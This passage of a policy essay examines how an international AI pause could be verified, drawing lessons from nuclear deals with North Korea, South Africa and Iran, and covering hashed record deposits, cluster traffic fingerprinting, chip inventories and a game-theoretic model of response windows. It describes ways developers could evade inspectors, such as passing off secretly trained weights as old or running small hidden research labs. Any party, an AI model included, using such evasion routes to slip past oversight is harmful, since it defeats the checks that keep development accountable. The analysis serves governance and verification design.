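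Nobody appears to have published a test of this sequence on AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) compares nuclear arms control with AI at length but mentions the Agreed Framework only briefly, as a deal that "just involved agreement to CSAs with the IAEA", meaning ordinary safeguards agreements. That description omits both the freeze and the postponement. The five premises are therefore a reconstruction of the best case for waiting, not any one author's published view.

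### What inspectors need on the first day

An inspector who wants to know whether 10,000 chips are training a forbidden model today gains little from learning how their owner used them in 2025. The MIRI draft's training limits require a list of old models, but even that list would not have to record how developers made them.

Checks on model weights are harder to postpone. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so a developer could secretly train a new one and pass it off as old. Unlike plutonium, a file of weights carries no physical trace of its age, and a copy is identical to the original. Inspectors would need a list of existing models that nobody can add to after the first day.

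*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the MIRI draft's lead author, catalogues 28 ways to check limits on AI research. In one of them, chips would run only models on a list of those that inspectors have approved. This would be hard to put into practice, because chips would have to prove which model they were running and today's hardware and software are proprietary.

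Research methods raise a similar problem. Under another of Scher's proposals, developers would submit the code for any training on monitored chips, and reviewers would check whether it used new methods that matter for frontier AI. Otherwise a secret project could find a method in a small laboratory and then apply it on a large, legal cluster. But reviewers can tell whether a method is new only if they know which methods existed when the restrictions began, including unpublished ones. Without a record from the first day, a developer who used a forbidden discovery could claim to have made it years earlier.

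Most incident records (reports of dangerous model behaviour, failed safeguards and stolen weights) have no bearing on whether anyone is training, so checking them could be postponed. There are two exceptions. If someone has stolen a model's weights, the list of who holds that model is wrong. If a model still in use has behaved dangerously, inspectors need to know before they approve it.

### Sealing the records at the start

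North Korea refused to preserve information because it saw preservation as the beginning of disclosure. Digital records make it easier to separate the two. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, the smallest change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A company could hand over hashes of its weights, code, training logs and incident reports on the first day, and keep the files until the accounting. If a file later gave the same hash, inspectors would know that nobody had altered it since. Scher mentions a version of this, a signed ledger of a company's software code that auditors could examine later.

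For work done after the agreement starts, engineers could make the record automatically. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. Taps on every outside connection copy the traffic in both directions.
2. A processor calculates a hash for each group of data packets.
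3. The hashes, and nothing else, travel to the inspectors on a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light, gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that no other information leaves. Both sides note when each hash arrives.
4. The operator stores the original traffic and records which requests and answers each hash covers.
5. Months later, the inspectors pick a hash. The operator sends the matching requests and answers to a separate facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hash.

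Suppose each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), each hash covers 150 packets, and two requests produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the operator must supply both requests to reproduce the hash.

Inspectors would not need to repeat everything. If a share *p* of the records is false and they check *k* records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

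$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If the declared work keeps passing such checks and accounts for nearly all the computing time, the operator cannot have had much left for anything else.

Storing the traffic would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would have to keep at most about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre, even under deliberately wasteful assumptions. They also found that hashes could leak secrets if each one covered a single token, because inspectors could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look up the match. Hashing longer stretches of traffic removes the problem.

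Nobody has built the device yet, and it would work only if the second facility could reproduce a model's output exactly, which current AI software often fails to do. Work whose results never leave the building would create no outgoing traffic to check, although it would still use computing time that the operator has to explain.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking AI training inside data centres, and much later work on recording first and checking afterwards derives from it. In his scheme, each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights it was training. The developer would keep the training data, the code and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, ask the developer which training run had produced them, and repeat parts of that run to test the answer.

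Neither method can show anything about work done before recording began. If a chip logged nothing in 2025, an inspector in 2028 will have no fingerprint to read, and nobody can hash traffic that is already gone. For earlier work, a developer can only hash its old files. A hash proves that a file existed on the first day of the agreement and has not changed since, but the developer might have forged the log the week before or left a model out altogether. Sealing therefore protects the records a party chooses to hand over but cannot establish that they are complete. The IAEA could never settle whether North Korea's declaration was complete.

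A hash does not preserve the file, so inspectors cannot recover the contents from it if the developer deletes the original. To address this, the parties could treat a missing file as a breach or keep encrypted copies under joint seal. Evidence outside the developer's control, such as electricity bills, invoices from cloud companies and the memories of former staff, could help inspectors check the sealed files, but much of it would be lost or forgotten during a long wait.

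### What South Africa and Iran suggest about waiting

South Africa's case is the best evidence that an accounting can be done late. Nobody had sealed the country's enrichment records before the IAEA began its 21-month reconstruction. The records survived and proved useful because the government had given up its weapons and wanted inspectors to believe that it had.

If a country had sincerely decided to stop, an AI company there that had kept its logs could probably give a similarly late account. Sealing the logs would help more when the government's attitude is uncertain, because it rules out later forgery. But it can't replace cooperation, because the owner can still refuse to open the file.

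Iran is an example of what happens to a good baseline when monitoring stops. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched up to 60 percent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that portion. The 440.9 kilograms contained at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten weapons.

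Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States followed on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo to report on the damaged sites and their uranium "at the earliest possible time", without setting a date. By 12 November Iran had let inspectors into several undamaged sites, but it had not delivered the report or opened the damaged ones. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month. It had not seen Iran's stock for five months and acknowledged that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of it.

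The June figure remains a good record of what Iran had in June, but it is little help in determining where the uranium was in November, because the material can be moved. Similarly, a training log that a developer sealed in 2026 would be just as informative in 2029, but a list of chips would begin to go out of date as soon as inspectors stopped checking it. Negotiators could therefore postpone examining the logs, but not the chip count.

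### Hidden models and small secret laboratories

Hidden models and methods are more like hidden chips than hidden plutonium, because they are useful during the pause. A party could use a hidden model that is good at AI research to find better methods, or use a hidden method to get more capability from whatever computing power it had.

This work might need very little equipment. A 2025 study by Peter Barnett, cited by Scher, found that about half of the algorithmic advances used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing capacity, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. At 40 percent of their peak speed, eight H100s would do that much work in less than four days. Eight H100s and 10²¹ FLOP are both below the thresholds for the MIRI draft's controls on chips and training. A laboratory of this size would break only the draft's rules on research,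 and inspectors could miss it even with a perfect chip inventory and perfect power meters.

Scher also argues that small laboratories may not get far. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at scale. A secret group would eventually need a big cluster, and the agreement would place inspectors at the biggest ones. Criminal penalties would also deter many of the few people with the necessary skills. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

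If AI systems can do the research, a secret project would need chips but hardly any experts, leaving fewer people to recruit, interview or turn into whistleblowers. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for this reason, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways of finding them. One model for encouraging whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme for people who report financial fraud, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

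Secret research also makes the accounting harder. If inspectors first ask about methods in the third year, they will have no way to tell a method discovered during the pause from one that a company discovered earlier and never published. A sealed deposit on the first day would solve this for honest parties and hinder dishonest ones, since nobody could later use an undeposited method or model on monitored chips. North Korea had no such reason to declare everything, because it could have put undeclared plutonium into a bomb without anyone's permission. The restriction on monitored chips would not affect a project run entirely on hidden ones.

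### How the time to respond shrinks

Researchers have studied the premise about response time most closely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances both through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, though it picks them up more slowly as the gap closes. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader.

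Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that cheats later has more chips to cheat with. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. The leader therefore loses more than half of its time to respond over two years, even though neither side has broken the agreement.

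To find out when this would destroy the agreement, Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. Monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of *m* discoveries a month, so the chance of discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. A cheat who is found out ends up in a race, worth 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

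$$2.5 \ge 1.0\,(1 - e^{-mw}) + 3.2\,e^{-mw}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{2.2}{1.5} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

A shorter window thus calls for more monitoring. Each country pays 27*m* for it and gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if

$$w \ge \frac{0.383}{0.056} \approx 6.9 \text{ months}$$

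The follower's catch-up time drops below that level at month 18.9. From then on, deterring a secret programme would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. The date changes a lot when Gan varies the inputs.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which cooperation is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model stops applying |
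| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never worth it |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months, so after month 31.8 too little time would remain for a secret programme to catch up before the pause ends. Reaching that month does not mean cooperation has failed.

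These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the values and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and assumed that discoveries are always true and public. Kimpson's experiments with power monitoring, where false alarms were possible, suggest that actual discoveries would be less clear-cut. Gan also treats the follower overtaking the frozen leader as decisive, but in the same model the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. Overtaking therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

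The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, and it is a reason not to postpone the accounting for long. An AI accounting that took as long as South Africa's would end after month 18.9 even if it began on the first day.

Concealment would shorten the window further. Consider a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research. At the start of the pause, Gan's formula for its catch-up time simplifies to

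$$T = 12 \log_2\left(2 - 2^{-L/12}\right)$$

where *L* is the number of months by which it trails. If it trails by six months, *T* is about 4.4 months. If it has hidden a better model and really trails by three, *T* is about 2.6 months, little more than half of what the leader believes. So the size of the response window depends partly on the very facts that the parties would be postponing.

In this model, catch-up time falls only because computing power grows, so it would hold steady if neither country added chips. An agreement that restricted chip production, as the MIRI draft would, could therefore postpone the accounting longer than one that restricted only training.

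### What would make a party disclose later

The United States planned to use reactor parts as an incentive for North Korea to account for its past nuclear activities, but the project never reached the point where the parts could be delivered. An AI agreement might offer new chips, higher training limits or a date for ending the pause. Chips would work best with countries that have to import them, and less well with China, which has its own chip factories.

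An agreement between the United States and China would have the advantage that both countries have past work to account for, since both have trained AI models and developed secret methods, whereas in the Korean deal only North Korea did. They could open sealed records in matching instalments, so that neither disclosed everything before the other had started. Fixed calendar dates would also be safer than construction milestones, which slipped by years in Korea and delayed the accounting.

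As a last resort, a country can threaten to leave. Gan finds that a threat to resume development is believable only if the country would gain more from recovering its position than it would lose through the extra cost and danger of a race. In the main example the gain is 1.2 and the loss is 0.8, so the threat is believable. Gan also ran the model with catastrophe risks from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, a race that broke out at the start of the pause would have an 80 percent chance of ending in disaster. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race, so its threat is not believable until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

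The governments most worried about AI would therefore have the strongest reasons to agree to a freeze, but their threats to end it if the other side withheld an accounting would be the least believable. Washington faced a milder form of this problem, because cutting off the oil that North Korea received in return for the freeze also ended the freeze. Threats of smaller penalties, such as delaying a shipment of chips, would be more believable.

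### Which records could wait

| Record | What inspectors need on the first day | What a party could gain by hiding it | Is waiting tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past training runs | Which models are old | Little, apart from the model or method that the run produced | Yes, if developers hash their logs at the start |
| Existing model weights | Hashes of all highly capable models, and who holds them | A lot, if the model can do AI research | Not for the list; yes for how developers made the models |
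| Research methods | A sealed deposit of unpublished methods | A lot, because small groups can use them on few chips | Only for opening the deposit, and only for a limited time |
| Incident records | Thefts of weights, and dangerous behaviour by models still in use | Approval for a model that inspectors might have rejected | Yes for the rest, if developers hash the reports and staff can speak freely later |

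The entry for research methods is the least certain. Some methods exist only in people's heads or as small adjustments scattered through a company's code, so even an honest developer would struggle to write them all down in time.

### Whether to insist on disclosure first

If a government that distrusts its rival demanded all of this before stopping anything, it could prevent an agreement, and both sides would go on training larger models. American officials believed that North Korea would have rejected any deal that required an early accounting. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections in the arms talks that ended in 1972, for fear of espionage, and the two sides relied on satellites instead. AI companies' methods are valuable commercial and military secrets, so full disclosure would give a rival much of what it wanted to learn.

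Baker offers the best historical support for starting with limited verification. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. Governments accepted inspections of research reactors before inspections of all nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments have the political will.

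Baker notes that the IAEA's older system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that governments greatly strengthened it only after Iraq had come close to building a weapon despite inspections. An incomplete system must be able to expand without a new negotiation each time. The Agreed Framework failed at this because inspectors gained no new powers at the frozen plants in eight years, and every request for more access led to another negotiation.

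Sealed deposits would reduce the conflict between the two positions, since a party could hand over hashes without revealing its methods. Governments might well refuse to open their training records before a freeze, but they would have a weaker case for refusing to seal them. The chip count would still require parties to disclose information, including the locations of data centres. Baker points out that nearly all states have declared where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.
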